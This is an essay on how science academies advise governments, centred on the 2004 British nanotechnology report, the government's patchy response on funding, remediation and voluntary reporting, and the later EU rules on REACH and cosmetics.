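# What academy reports on nanotechnology and geoengineering teach about advising on advanced AI

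## Science academies, early advice and how to measure its influence

A science academy is a self-governing body of elected scientists. Most academies honour achievement and support research, and many also advise governments. One of the oldest is the Royal Society in London, founded in 1660. Its Fellows elect a governing Council from among themselves, and policy advice is one of its standing roles. The United States has three national academies, for sciences, engineering and medicine, which work together as the National Academies. An 1863 act of Congress created the National Academy of Sciences. According to Wikipedia's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine*, the act requires the academy to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department asks.

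Governments have often made that kind of request to academies when a technology is new. Academies advised on nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of billionths of a metre) from 2004 and on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming) from 2009. Both fields were young, few rules covered them, and nobody knew much about the harm they might do. Advanced AI now poses a comparable problem for advisers. The earlier reports are only a handful of documents to learn from, but governments have had years to act on them or ignore them.

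### Who asks, who pays and who writes

An American study usually starts with a sponsor, most often a federal agency. Before a committee exists, academy staff and board members agree with the sponsor on a "statement of task", which sets the questions, duration and cost. According to the National Academy of Engineering, a governing board must then approve the statement, often changes it, and occasionally rejects a study because the sponsor has framed it badly. This early step determines much of a report's framing, meaning what it treats as the problem and therefore which risks and remedies it considers. Reviewers later check that the committee has answered the whole task and not gone beyond it.

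Committee members serve as individual experts and do not represent organisations. Staff look for a balance of perspectives and ask candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. One recent committee re-examined the "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion on which the US Environmental Protection Agency based its power to regulate greenhouse gases. According to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, its members included a former oil and gas consultant and a former Chevron fellow alongside climate scientists, and some disclosed investments in fossil fuel companies. Selection matters because the members write the findings. The CSPI, an American consumer group that studied how the academies nominate committees, argued that a committee's composition strongly influences its conclusions. It did not assess any single report, so its argument concerns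 the risk of bias rather than proven cases.

Committees mostly gather evidence in public and deliberate in private. The draft then goes to outside experts whose names the committee does not learn until publication. Under the National Academies' review rules, these reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree. The committee must consider every comment but may reject any of them, and one or two outside arbiters decide whether its responses are adequate. The sponsor cannot change the text. The rules also require committees to say when a conclusion rests on a value judgement, and to direct each recommendation at a specific actor with the authority or ability to carry it out.

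The National Academies make two further commitments that are hard to keep when advising on new technologies. In *Principles and practices that guide our work*, they promise not to take on work "for which an evidence base is insufficient", and to avoid projects that would require value judgements. Advice on a new technology nearly always involves thin evidence and some judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Applied strictly, the principles would rule out a good deal of early advice. In practice, much depends on how the statement of task words the question.

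British academies work in broadly similar ways. The government commissions many of the Academy of Medical Sciences' major policy projects. The Academy normally issues a public call for evidence, sends the draft to a review committee chaired by a Fellow, and then asks its Council to approve it.

Sponsors cannot edit American academy reports, but they can stop paying for them. Zhang's *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (2026) reported that spending at the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. The council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. In July 2026, days after the academies published a report on how far climate change influences individual weather events, President Trump told officials to consider barring them from federal funds (Zhang,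 *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*, 2026). Private money does not easily solve this problem, since House Republicans had already objected to the foundations that helped pay for the same study. The dispute was still going on at the end of September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026).

### Consensus studies, rapid consultations and briefings

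The most comprehensive type of report from the US National Academies is the consensus study, in which an appointed committee agrees on findings and usually on recommendations. Once the report passes review, it represents the institution's position. These studies commonly take a year or more, which is a long time in a fast-moving field.

A rapid expert consultation gives up breadth of agreement to gain speed. The National Academies used the format heavily from March 2020, when the federal official in charge of emergency health preparedness needed answers about COVID-19. Their *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* describes it as a short written product with accelerated review. Three experts wrote a more recent one, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), with money from a family fund. Outside reviewers read it,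 but its acknowledgments place responsibility for the content entirely on the individual authors, so an official who cites it as the academies' verdict overstates its authority.

Academies also publish briefings and workshop proceedings. A briefing summarises existing evidence for officials or legislators in a few pages. Practice varies between academies, but a briefing seldom involves a full committee or new recommendations. Proceedings record what speakers said at a workshop, without endorsement from the other participants. These differences affect any judgement of influence, because a government turns down specific advice, often advice it paid for, when it ignores a consensus study but not when it ignores a briefing.

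### The Collingridge dilemma

All early advice runs into a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

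Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma have the same cause. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that harms show up as firms build products, sell them widely and fit them into daily life. The same process creates investors, jobs, habits and infrastructure that make a change of course expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In the 1900s a British Royal Commission picked out dust from untarred roads as the car's most serious problem, a reasonable judgment from what the commissioners could see at the time.

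Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that many authors cite the dilemma and skip these remedies. They include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can easily correct, and making experts less dogmatic. He put more weight on recovering from bad forecasts than on forecasting. An early academy report can therefore be useful even if it fails to predict the right harm, if it leads a government to start monitoring or to delay a commitment that would be hard to undo.

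### Kinds of caution

Advisers who want caution can recommend several measures with overlapping names. A precautionary measure is a restriction that a government adopts before anyone has proved harm, because the evidence is missing. A moratorium is an agreed halt to research, production or use, usually until stated conditions are met. Under a voluntary code, organisations promise to follow certain rules and risk only their reputation if they break them. Regulators and courts enforce binding law. "Precautionary" describes the reason for a rule, "moratorium" its content, and "voluntary" or "binding" whether it is legally enforced, so a single halt can be both precautionary and voluntary.

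Genetic engineering shows how a voluntary moratorium can lead to binding rules for some researchers. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists worldwide to join a voluntary, precautionary moratorium on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under graded safety precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that were binding on the scientists it funded but voluntary for private companies.

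Each instrument has a drawback under Collingridge's dilemma. A moratorium preserves the period when a technology is easy to steer, but a complete halt can also stop the research that would show when to lift it. A code is quick to revise but easy to ignore. Because legislation is binding, a legislature that guesses wrong early on may take years to correct the mistake.

### Four tests of influence

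An academy report has influence when a government, or another body with power to act, does something differently because of it. Investigators can't observe that causal link directly, but they can look for four kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead them in a different way.

The simplest kind of influence occurs when a body carries out a recommendation addressed to it. Good evidence would be a dated decision, preferably with a formal reply accepting the advice. Berg's committee asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee on the new experiments, and the NIH did so within three months. Few cases are this clear, because agencies help to define the committee's task and often give it evidence, and the committee must then recommend things those agencies are able to do. A committee may simply learn what an agency already intends and recommend it. Ruling this out requires knowing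 whether the plan appeared in the agency's own papers before the report was published.

A legislature may also adopt the substance of the advice in law, with or without naming the source. The evidence of influence is fairly strong if the statute contains an unusual definition, threshold or duty that first appeared in the report, or if legislators cited the report when they debated the clause. A general duty to "assess risks" is very weak evidence, because campaigners, companies, other advisory bodies and recent scandals also shape laws, and the same few scientists may have advised both the academy and the ministry.

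New funding is another possible sign of a report's influence. The National Academies credit some of their reports with being instrumental in enabling new research programmes. Evidence of this would be a new budget line, created after publication, for the research the committee recommended and at roughly the scale it proposed. But the enthusiasm that leads an agency to pay for a study may also lead it to pay for the research, and spending in a fashionable field tends to rise anyway. A rise is stronger evidence when it breaks with the earlier trend. Agencies can also relabel old projects, so the total may grow while the work stays the same.

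The last sign of influence is that people use the report's terms in later debate. If officials, campaigners and especially opponents of the advice all argue using a committee's categories, the committee has shaped what they argue about. This influence can outlast any budget, but it is hard to attribute to one document because committees often borrow terms from specialists. The terms can also spread while governments ignore the advice.

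The absence of a trace is also weak evidence that a report had no influence. The report may have prevented something, such as a hasty ban or a reckless subsidy, and events that did not happen leave few records. Comparing countries helps a little. If a country without an academy report took the same step at the same time, the report probably was not the cause.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

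In a 2003 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, David Cash, William Clark and colleagues proposed a widely used account of why some expert advice affects decisions and some does not. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists communicate eruption warnings. The group's longer 2002 working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, defines the three qualities they found effective advice needs.

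Salience means that the advice is relevant to a choice the decision maker currently faces. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions the assessors asked, and they largely ignored the answers. Credibility means that the audience finds the science technically sound and its source trustworthy. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate assessment body, sought credibility through peer review and careful vetting of participants. Legitimacy means that the audience regards the process as fair and open to its concerns. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question its legitimacy because so few of their own scientists took part.

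Cash and colleagues argue that advice must reach some minimum level of relevance, credibility and legitimacy, and that raising one can lower another. Working closely with officials makes advice more relevant but can make the science look political. These qualities also depend on how the audience sees the advice. When the US academies decided to fast-track their study of the endangerment finding, a senior House Republican called it "a blatant partisan act", the American Institute of Physics reported. The committee's safeguards could not settle that complaint because it was about the decision to hold the study at all.

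The working paper's cases come from water management, farming, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where the people who needed advice mostly knew what they had to decide. A minister who receives a report on a technology at an early stage may have no decision to make yet, and salience is then the hardest of the three to achieve.

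## The 2004 British nanotechnology report and the government's response

In June 2003 the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology together. He had no nanotechnology bill or licence to decide on, so the advice could easily have been irrelevant to his work. But he faced a public argument about the technology that looked likely to get worse.

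### Grey goo, genetically modified crops and the commission

Part of the argument was about grey goo, the imagined disaster in which self-replicating machines too small to see consume everything around them. The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. If every copy does the same, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of predatory nanomachines, reached a large readership, and in the spring of 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The prince wrote a year later that he had never used the expression.

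Campaigners had more ordinary worries about toxic particles and a lack of regulation. The Canada-based organisation ETC Group had called for a moratorium. British ministers had also just been through the dispute over genetically modified crops, in which public distrust grew until supermarkets took the products off their shelves. Anthony Seaton, a lung disease specialist who joined the academies' working group, saw signs of "battle lines" for a similar fight over nanotechnology. He recalled them in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection in which 28 people looked back on the academies' report after five years.

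Corporate Watch (2004), a British group that investigates companies, suspected that Sainsbury only wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists pronounce nanotechnology safe. The group opposed the industry and was guessing at his motives. But even a minister who seeks advice to calm an argument cannot be sure of getting the advice he hopes for. Corporate Watch concluded that the plan had backfired, because the academies supported several of the campaigners' complaints.

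### From grey goo to free nanoparticles

Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the working group. Its members included physicists, chemists and Seaton, as well as the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the social psychologist Nick Pidgeon, Deirdre Hutton of the National Consumer Council and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt. The group invited evidence from anyone, published it online, held workshops with interested parties and paid for a public survey, in which 29% of people said they had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer some definition of it. Richard Jones, a Sheffield physicist who was not a member, later took both the membership and the recommendations as signs of a new openness among scientists. The group's breadth gave its advice a claim to legitimacy as well as credibility, since critics could not easily say that nanotechnologists had assessed their own field.

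The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) on 29 July. The report put grey goo in an annex. The working group found no evidence that anyone would be able to build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and according to Seaton its physicists could settle the point from first principles. A committee of the US academies later examined Drexler's wider idea of molecular manufacturing at more length. The working group preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because the field is a collection of unrelated techniques that share only their tiny scale. It concluded that most of them posed no new risk to health or safety. It was concerned about free nanoparticles, which are manufactured particles under about 100 nanometres that are not fixed inside a material, and carbon nanotubes, which are hollow threads of carbon a few nanometres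 wide.

There are two reasons to think a chemical may be more toxic in this form than in bulk. The first is that smaller particles have more surface area per gram. Reactions with living tissue happen at surfaces, so the same dose by weight can do more harm. A sphere of diameter *d* and density *ρ* has a surface area of 6/(*ρd*) per unit of mass, so halving the diameter doubles the surface area per gram. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment also used in sunscreens, has about 0.7 square metres of surface per gram when its particles are two micrometres wide, and about 70 when they are 20 nanometres wide. The proportion of atoms at the surface also rises, from about 5% in a particle of 30 nanometres to about half in one of three nanometres.

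The second reason is that very small particles can probably enter cells more easily than large ones, and by different routes. A material's properties can also change greatly at this scale. Gold, for example, is among the least reactive elements in bulk, but gold nanoparticles are an effective catalyst, and at around two nanometres they can bind to DNA. So even if a chemical is harmless as a powder, a regulator cannot infer that it is harmless as a nanoparticle.

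None of this proved that any particular nanoparticle caused disease, and in 2004 there were few toxicological studies of manufactured ones. Seaton explained that the group reasoned by analogy with small particles that people had already breathed in large numbers. It compared roughly round nanoparticles to air pollution and nanotubes to asbestos, whose long, thin, durable fibres resist the immune cells that normally clear the lungs and so cause lasting inflammation. Seaton, who wrote that part of the report, thought the mere mention of asbestos persuaded doubters that the group was not protecting the establishment. The comparison also gave researchers a question they could test.

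Focusing on free particles made the problem manageable. A player cannot inhale a nanotube locked inside a tennis racket, although workers may handle it loose in the factory and the racket will eventually wear out or become waste. The focus also put toxicology at the centre, which left less room for asking who would gain from the technology or control it. The working group discussed such questions, including whether nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but these questions drew much less attention afterwards.

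### What the academies recommended

The working group addressed most of its 21 recommendations to named government departments, regulators or research funders. It asked chemical regulators to treat a substance in the form of nanoparticles or nanotubes as a new substance, which would trigger safety testing even if the bulk chemical had been on sale for decades. Qasim Chaudhry, a British government scientist, recalled that until then people had argued "again and again" that nanomaterials were no different from bulk materials and needed no new tests. Britain could not change the testing rules alone because chemicals law was largely European.

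The group wanted a scientific advisory committee to assess free nanoparticles fully before manufacturers used them in consumer goods, and it wanted product labels to list these particles. It also wanted factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous and try to keep them out of waste.

The working group's strictest proposal concerned remediation, the cleaning of polluted land and water. Engineers can inject tiny iron particles into the ground to break down pollutants such as PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, but this deliberately releases large quantities of free nanoparticles into the environment. The group asked the government to prohibit the practice until research had shown that its likely benefits outweighed its likely risks. This would have been a binding, precautionary moratorium on one use of nanotechnology. The group saw no case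 for the general moratorium that ETC Group had asked for, but it also rejected calls for business as usual.

The prohibition would last until research was done, so the group asked Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for the main public funders of science, to set up an interdisciplinary centre. The centre would advise regulators and study how toxic the particles were, how long they persisted, whether they built up in living things and how people came into contact with them. The academies put the cost at £5–6 million a year for ten years. They wanted a centre because they doubted that "responsive mode" funding, in which scientists propose projects and compete for grants, would produce a planned programme across several disciplines.

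The remaining proposals were about process. The group called for public dialogue early enough to "inform key decisions" about the technology, and for ethics to be part of young researchers' training. It also asked for independent reviews of the government's progress after two and five years. Few advisers arrange in advance for someone to check what happened to their advice, and without the two-year review much less about this case would be on the public record.

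### The government's reply

The trade department published HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* (2005) in February 2005, though a Royal Society web page dates it to 2006. Ministers accepted the precautionary approach, rejected a moratorium, agreed to the two reviews and promised "an immediate programme of research" on toxicity and exposure. They said they expected substantial progress within two years.

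The government did not, however, set up the centre or provide new money for the research. Scientists were to apply for grants through the ordinary responsive mode, which the academies had warned against. Two new committees of officials would coordinate the work. One dealt with policy across departments, and the other, the Nanotechnology Research Coordination Group, drew up 19 research priorities but had no power to fund them.

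The Council for Science and Technology, the government's most senior advisory body on science, carried out the two-year review. In *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), the council checked whether ministers had kept their promises, and deliberately did not ask whether the promises were right. It praised much of the progress. Britain chaired the new international committee on nanotechnology standards, the workplace safety regulator had advised employers to limit exposure, and departments had commissioned reviews of their regulations.

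Some of this would probably have happened without the academies. Peter Hatto, who chaired the standards committees, noted that the British committee existed months before the report came out. The standards work is therefore weak evidence of the report's influence, although the report may have helped it win support. By 2009, Hatto was complaining that the government meant to halve its funding for the work that year and end it the next.

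The Council was most disappointed by the government's research on risk. Over five years the government had spent about £13 million to understand the risks and social effects of nanomaterials. Nearly £10 million of that went on methods of measurement, leaving about £3 million for toxicology and for effects on health and the environment. That is £0.6 million a year, roughly a ninth of what the academies had asked for. Over the same period one research council was awarding £40 million a year in nanotechnology grants, and the trade department had committed £90 million over six years to help companies bring nanotechnologies to market. The five-year total includes years before the report, so it does not measure the government's response exactly, but the newer grants were small too. One of the larger programmes, on environmental effects, was worth £500,000.

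The Council blamed the funding method more than any individual department. Basic toxicology is necessary but rarely original, so it tends to lose funding to more exciting science, which the Council thought research councils were right to prefer. It concluded that safety should not depend on whether an academic wins a grant. It supported the academies' figure of £5–6 million a year and noted that this was a modest share of the roughly £90 million the government had spent on nanotechnology in 2004. It suggested that departments commission research directly or that ministers reserve part of the commercial programme for safety, but it did not ask for the centre.

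Spending less was partly defensible, because the safety regulator and its laboratory contributed only £643,000 to two European projects with combined budgets of £35.3 million and received all the results. The Council considered this good value but warned that Britain could not keep contributing to such projects without researchers of its own.

The academies were harsher. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), the Royal Society's joint submission to the review with the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that Britain had lost the lead it had gained by commissioning the report. The academies still wanted a centre, though they would accept a "virtual" one that linked existing institutions. They also pointed out that, in the regulatory reviews, the regulators had concluded that they could not say whether the existing rules were adequate until somebody filled the gaps in the science.

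### Remediation and voluntary reporting

The same gap affected the proposed ban on using free nanoparticles for remediation. A review for the environment department, Defra, found that much environmental law did not cover nanomaterials. According to the Royal Society, officials could not prohibit the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm, but the academies had proposed the ban because that evidence was missing.

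Ministers instead asked industry to hold back, and apparently it did. The Council for Science and Technology reported that the Environment Agency knew of no use of nanoparticles for remediation in Britain, although several contractors had expressed an interest. The government had achieved the practical effect of the recommendation without legal force. The Council also worried that if nobody paid for the research that could justify lifting the restraint, Britain might needlessly lose the benefit of iron particles, which looked like a promising way to clean contaminated soil.

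The government also relied on voluntary reporting to find out what companies were making. In September 2006 Defra launched a two-year reporting scheme that invited manufacturers, importers, users and researchers to submit whatever they knew about the properties of their nanomaterials. The industry association supported it in principle, but companies feared that rivals could obtain their secrets under freedom of information law. Defra and the association discussed having trade bodies pass the data on anonymously. Three organisations submitted data in the first quarter, and the total was only about a dozen when the scheme ended in 2008.

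The academies had urged Defra in 2006 to make reporting compulsory quickly if few companies took part. The Council also wanted Defra to consider compulsion if the scheme failed, though only as a last resort. When the scheme ended, Defra did not make reporting compulsory. The low turnout is not surprising, because companies that reported gave away information and exposed themselves to questions, and they would have lost nothing by staying silent. The low turnout also left regulators without a list of the nanomaterials in use, so they could hardly judge which particles to test first.

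At least some companies acted on the general advice to be careful. Thomas Swan, a chemical manufacturer in County Durham, kept its small quantities of nanotube waste in secure storage until the government could say how to dispose of it. It is unclear whether the academies' report was the reason. A manufacturer that had heard nanotubes compared with asbestos would have had good commercial reasons to do the same, though by Seaton's account the report made nanotube producers aware of the danger.

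### Public dialogue

Public dialogue was cheap, and on this the government did much more of what the academies had asked. It gave £120,000 to Nanodialogues, a set of experiments in public discussion, and £50,000 to Small Talk, which brought scientists and the public together. It also paid about £90,000 for a group to study what such projects achieved. A separate Nanojury, without government money, asked 15 randomly chosen people about the technology.

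One Nanodialogues experiment asked members of the public about using nanoparticles to clean polluted land. They recommended that nobody use the particles until their long-term effects were known, which is close to the condition the academies had set. Small Talk found that people worried less about particular hazards than about whether the regulators they would rely on could do their job. Participants expected the government to be funding research on the risks, but the Council observed that it was not funding enough.

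It was hard to find a decision that any of this had changed. The organisers had little contact with the officials who might have used the results, and critics found many of the conclusions too general for policy. Donald Bruce, an ethicist who contributed to the Responsible Nano Forum collection, thought the early projects were wrong to treat nanotechnology as one subject. A later exercise on nanotechnology in healthcare did better. The research council for engineering and physical sciences ran it with a specific funding programme in mind, and Jones believed it had begun to affect where the money went.

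Tee Rogers-Hayden and Nick Pidgeon asked in a 2007 article whether the inquiry amounted to "upstream" engagement, meaning public discussion before a technology has important applications or fixed opposing camps. The inquiry did come early, as the survey showed, but people who have barely heard of a technology can more easily say what they want from its regulators, as they did in Small Talk, than what they want from the technology itself. Jones thought the slow start on toxicology made this problem worse. The safety question was still open in 2009, and it dominated public discussion and crowded out the longer-term consequences that early dialogue was supposed to address.

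### Verdicts after five years

David Santillo, a Greenpeace scientist, assessed all 21 recommendations in the Responsible Nano Forum collection. He said he had tried to be positive and found it "quite difficult". The table gives his verdicts on the main recommendations.

| What the academies asked for | Santillo's verdict in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Studies of a product's effects from manufacture to disposal | Beginning, but still largely theoretical |
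| A research centre | Some consortia exist, with their research in its infancy |
| Avoiding releases to the environment | No indication that this was happening |
| Treating nanoparticles as hazardous in the workplace | Most manufacturers in richer countries probably did, but this was hard to verify |
| A ban on use in remediation | No evidence of restrictions, existing or planned |
| Safety assessment before use in consumer products | "IF ONLY!" |
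| Labels on consumer products | "IF ONLY!" |
| Standards | Well under way, with a British lead |
| Attention to ethical and social questions | Little evidence of it |
| Independent review | The 2007 review had taken place |

On several others, including medical devices, he admitted that he did not know. He was not a neutral judge, because Greenpeace had wanted a moratorium. He also counted developments outside Britain, which partly explains why he saw no restriction on remediation where the Council had seen a successful one. Another reason is that he was looking for a rule, whereas Britain had an understanding with industry.

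Andrew Maynard, then chief science adviser to a nanotechnology project at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, made a similar complaint. He cited a count of 45 sites around the world where engineers were releasing unbound nanoparticles to clean soil and groundwater, and said this went against the academies' recommendation. But the academies had addressed that recommendation to the British government, which had no authority over sites abroad. The count is evidence that foreign governments and companies did not adopt the British caution, but not that Britain broke with it.

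The collection took its title from Maynard's broader judgement that people treated the report as a landmark, which everyone knew about, but not as a beacon, because few took the time to read it. The government had just opened another consultation on a nanotechnology strategy. An anonymous industry contributor listed eight earlier reviews, strategies and consultations that companies had already read or answered, and suggested that someone go back to the 2004 report "and then do something about it".

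The report had a clearer effect on the debate. The Council used its definitions and its plural "nanotechnologies", and a trade union official used its distinction between free and fixed particles. Even Santillo, whose organisation had wanted a moratorium, measured progress against the academies' list. The working group's forecasts were patchy. Maynard pointed out that it had not foreseen the spread of consumer products containing nanoscale silver, which manufacturers use to kill bacteria. This omission mattered less because advice to test any free nanoparticle before selling it also covers silver.

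In the British case, the link between the report and a later experiment is easiest to trace for the question about asbestos. Ken Donaldson, a toxicologist at Edinburgh, said that Seaton's section of the report had given his laboratory and others a clear question, whether nanotubes can act like asbestos. In 2008 his team reported that long nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice caused asbestos-like damage, and that the effect depended on length. The pilot study did not show that workers would inhale enough long nanotubes, or that the tubes would travel far enough in the body, to cause disease. Seaton wrote that the work had answered one of the most pressing questions, but Donaldson said the answer was not yet clear. The researchers had worked on asbestos and air pollution before 2004 and already held grants, so they might have reached the question without the report.

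Seaton and Maynard both co-wrote that mouse study. They also contributed to the 2009 collection, as did Donaldson. He had sat on the Council's review group in 2007 with Mark Welland, a member of the original working group. Pidgeon, who was also in the working group, called the report "ground breaking" in the collection. Several of the people who judged the report had therefore written it, commented on drafts or evidence for it, or built research on it. This does not make their facts wrong, and the Council's spending figures came from the trade department. But their claims about what would have happened without the report deserve less weight. Seaton believed that it had prevented a fight like the one over genetically modified crops. Public awareness was low in the 2004 survey and still low, by Maynard's account, in 2009, so such a fight might not have happened anyway.

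For the same reason, Seaton's doubts carry more weight than his praise. He worked with the Edinburgh consortium that studied the safety of nanoparticles, and a centre with £5–6 million a year would have benefited people in his field. Yet he wrote that he had been less enthusiastic than most of the group about the sum and the structures it requested. He argued that any body that meets to examine one issue will call for more money for it without asking how it ranks against other issues. To someone who funds medical research, a theoretical risk from nanoparticles looked small beside pandemics, vaccines and diseases of the brain. He did not oppose the research, and he pointed out that a substantial effort had started with almost no new government money.

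Rob Aitken, who directed a nanoparticle safety service at the institute where the consortium was based, drew the opposite lesson. He called progress since 2004 "disappointing" and partly blamed the missing research strategy and centre. The trade association instead described a £3.7 million testing programme, run jointly by government and industry, as essentially what the academies had wanted, under another name.

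Seaton compared toxicology with the rest of medical research, where it ranked low, while the Council compared it with what the government was already spending to develop and sell nanotechnologies. The Council thought a few percent of that money should go on finding out whether the products were safe. Ministers could have accepted both arguments by funding toxicology from the commercial programme and leaving the medical budget alone. They had set aside none of that programme's £90 million for research on health, safety or the environment.

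## How European law took up the nanotechnology recommendations

Three of the 2004 recommendations were that nanoparticle ingredients be assessed for safety before use, that labels list them, and that chemicals law treat nanoparticles as new substances. These depended on the European Union (EU), which made most of the law on chemicals and consumer products. The Commission, the EU's executive, usually proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers then amend and adopt them. All three recommendations entered EU law in some form, the earliest after about five years and the latest after more than 15.

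### Why the chemicals law missed nanomaterials

The academies' advice on chemicals came at a good time, because the EU was already negotiating REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a law that would make companies submit safety data on the chemicals they sold. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that neither the existing rules nor the REACH draft required new tests when a company began making a familiar chemical as nanoparticles. They also suggested that, as evidence came in, regulators reconsider how much a company could make each year before it had to test. Parliament and the Council adopted REACH in December 2006 without any provision on nanomaterials.

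In *Regulatory Aspects of Nanomaterials* (2008), a review of all the relevant EU legislation, the European Commission maintained that REACH covered nanomaterials because they fell within its definition of a "substance". This reading was correct, but it caused trouble because REACH identifies a substance mainly by its chemistry. Titanium dioxide is therefore one substance whether its particles are two micrometres or 20 nanometres wide.

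A company has to register a substance only if it makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and has to write a chemical safety report only at ten tonnes or more. A firm that made 900 kilograms of a nanomaterial a year therefore didn't have to register it. Annual weight is a reasonable proxy for risk when comparing bulk chemicals, but a poor one if toxicity depends on surface area, as the academies argued. A tonne of titanium dioxide in 20-nanometre particles has as much surface area as 100 tonnes in two-micrometre particles, so by that measure the threshold was a hundred times too high for the smaller particles.

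Larger producers could also avoid testing nanoparticles. A company that sold a chemical as both nanoparticles and ordinary powder added the weights together and filed one dossier. No clause expressly required separate tests, so the company could rely on data from the ordinary powder, an inference the academies had warned against. REACH also gave companies until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register chemicals already on the market, with the latest deadline for the smallest tonnages.

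The Commission expected companies to update their dossiers when they introduced a nanoscale form, and noted that the European Chemicals Agency could request more than the standard data. Neither safeguard worked well. By early 2012 only seven registrations had identified the substance as a nanomaterial. In 2017 the agency's Board of Appeal annulled a request for data on nanoscale titanium dioxide, largely because REACH did not clearly oblige companies to supply them.

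### Parliament's objection in 2009

In its 2008 review, the Commission concluded that existing law "covers in principle" the risks of nanomaterials and that the main need was to implement it better, though it accepted that thresholds might have to change. Members of the European Parliament were not satisfied. In March 2009 the Parliament's environment committee adopted a report by Carl Schlyter, a Swedish Green, that asked for a principle of "no data, no market", according to *EP Committee Report Calls for "No Data, No Market" for Nanomaterials* (2009), a bulletin from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

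Five political groups then proposed a joint text to replace the committee's, and the full Parliament adopted it on 24 April. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, gives the vote as 362 to 4, while the news site Nanowerk (2009) reported 391 to 3. MEPs argued that better implementation was not enough, because a law cannot deal with a risk when nobody has the data or methods to assess it.

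They asked the Commission to review all relevant legislation within two years and to write a science-based definition of nanomaterials into it. They wanted laws on chemicals, food, workplaces, air, water and waste to address nanomaterials explicitly. They also wanted a public inventory of nanomaterials on the European market by June 2011 and the word "nano" on the labels of consumer products. Nanowerk reported that they wanted regulators to treat all nanomaterials as new substances, as the academies had recommended in 2004.

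The industry argued that REACH was already sufficient. Steffi Friedrichs, director of the Nanotechnology Industries Association, told Nanowerk that the law fully covered nanomaterials and already treated them as distinct from their bulk forms. Schlyter wanted a compulsory register because, he said, experience had shown that voluntary reporting by industry did not work. The failure of Britain's voluntary scheme the year before supported his claim.

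The resolution was not binding, but EUbusiness described the European Commission's next review, the *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (October 2012), as a response to it. In that review, the Commission still regarded REACH as the right framework but accepted that its technical annexes needed specific requirements for nanomaterials. It adopted those requirements six years later in Regulation 2018/1881, which took effect in January 2020.

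Companies that register a substance must now describe each of its nanoscale forms, or each group of similar forms, and supply safety information that applies to it. The academies had asked for this separate data. They had also wanted nanoscale forms treated as new substances, but the law still includes them in the parent substance's registration. Companies below the one-tonne threshold still don't have to register.

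### Cosmetics, food and biocides

Cosmetics law changed sooner. In 2004 manufacturers could put almost any ingredient in a cream without approval if it was not on a list of banned or restricted chemicals and they declared the product safe. The exception was UV filters, which an EU scientific committee had to assess first. The committee had cleared nanoscale titanium dioxide but lacked the data to judge zinc oxide. The academies wanted a similar check for every nanoparticle ingredient.

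In February 2008 the Commission proposed a milder rule, under which companies notifying a new product would state whether it contained nanomaterials. According to Bergeson & Campbell, Parliament approved a revised law on 24 March 2009, a month before its general resolution on nanomaterials. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1223/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), went much further than the Commission's proposal.

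The EU's cosmetics regulation created two routes for nanomaterials. Manufacturers may use a colorant, preservative or UV filter in nanoscale form only if the EU's list of permitted substances expressly includes that form, as the Croatian Ministry of Health's guidance to companies explains. In effect, these ingredients are assessed before use. For most other nanomaterials, a company must notify the Commission six months before it starts selling the product and submit the particle size, expected quantities, toxicological profile and likely exposure. The Commission may then ask its scientific committee for an opinion. If it does not, the company can sell the product without anyone having endorsed it, which falls short of the full assessment the academies recommended.

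Since July 2013, cosmetics labels have also had to show the word "nano" in brackets after the name of each nanoscale ingredient. A public catalogue of these ingredients was due by January 2014 but was still not online in 2016, according to *What if my cosmetic product contains nanomaterials?*, a guide by the consultancy EcoMundo.

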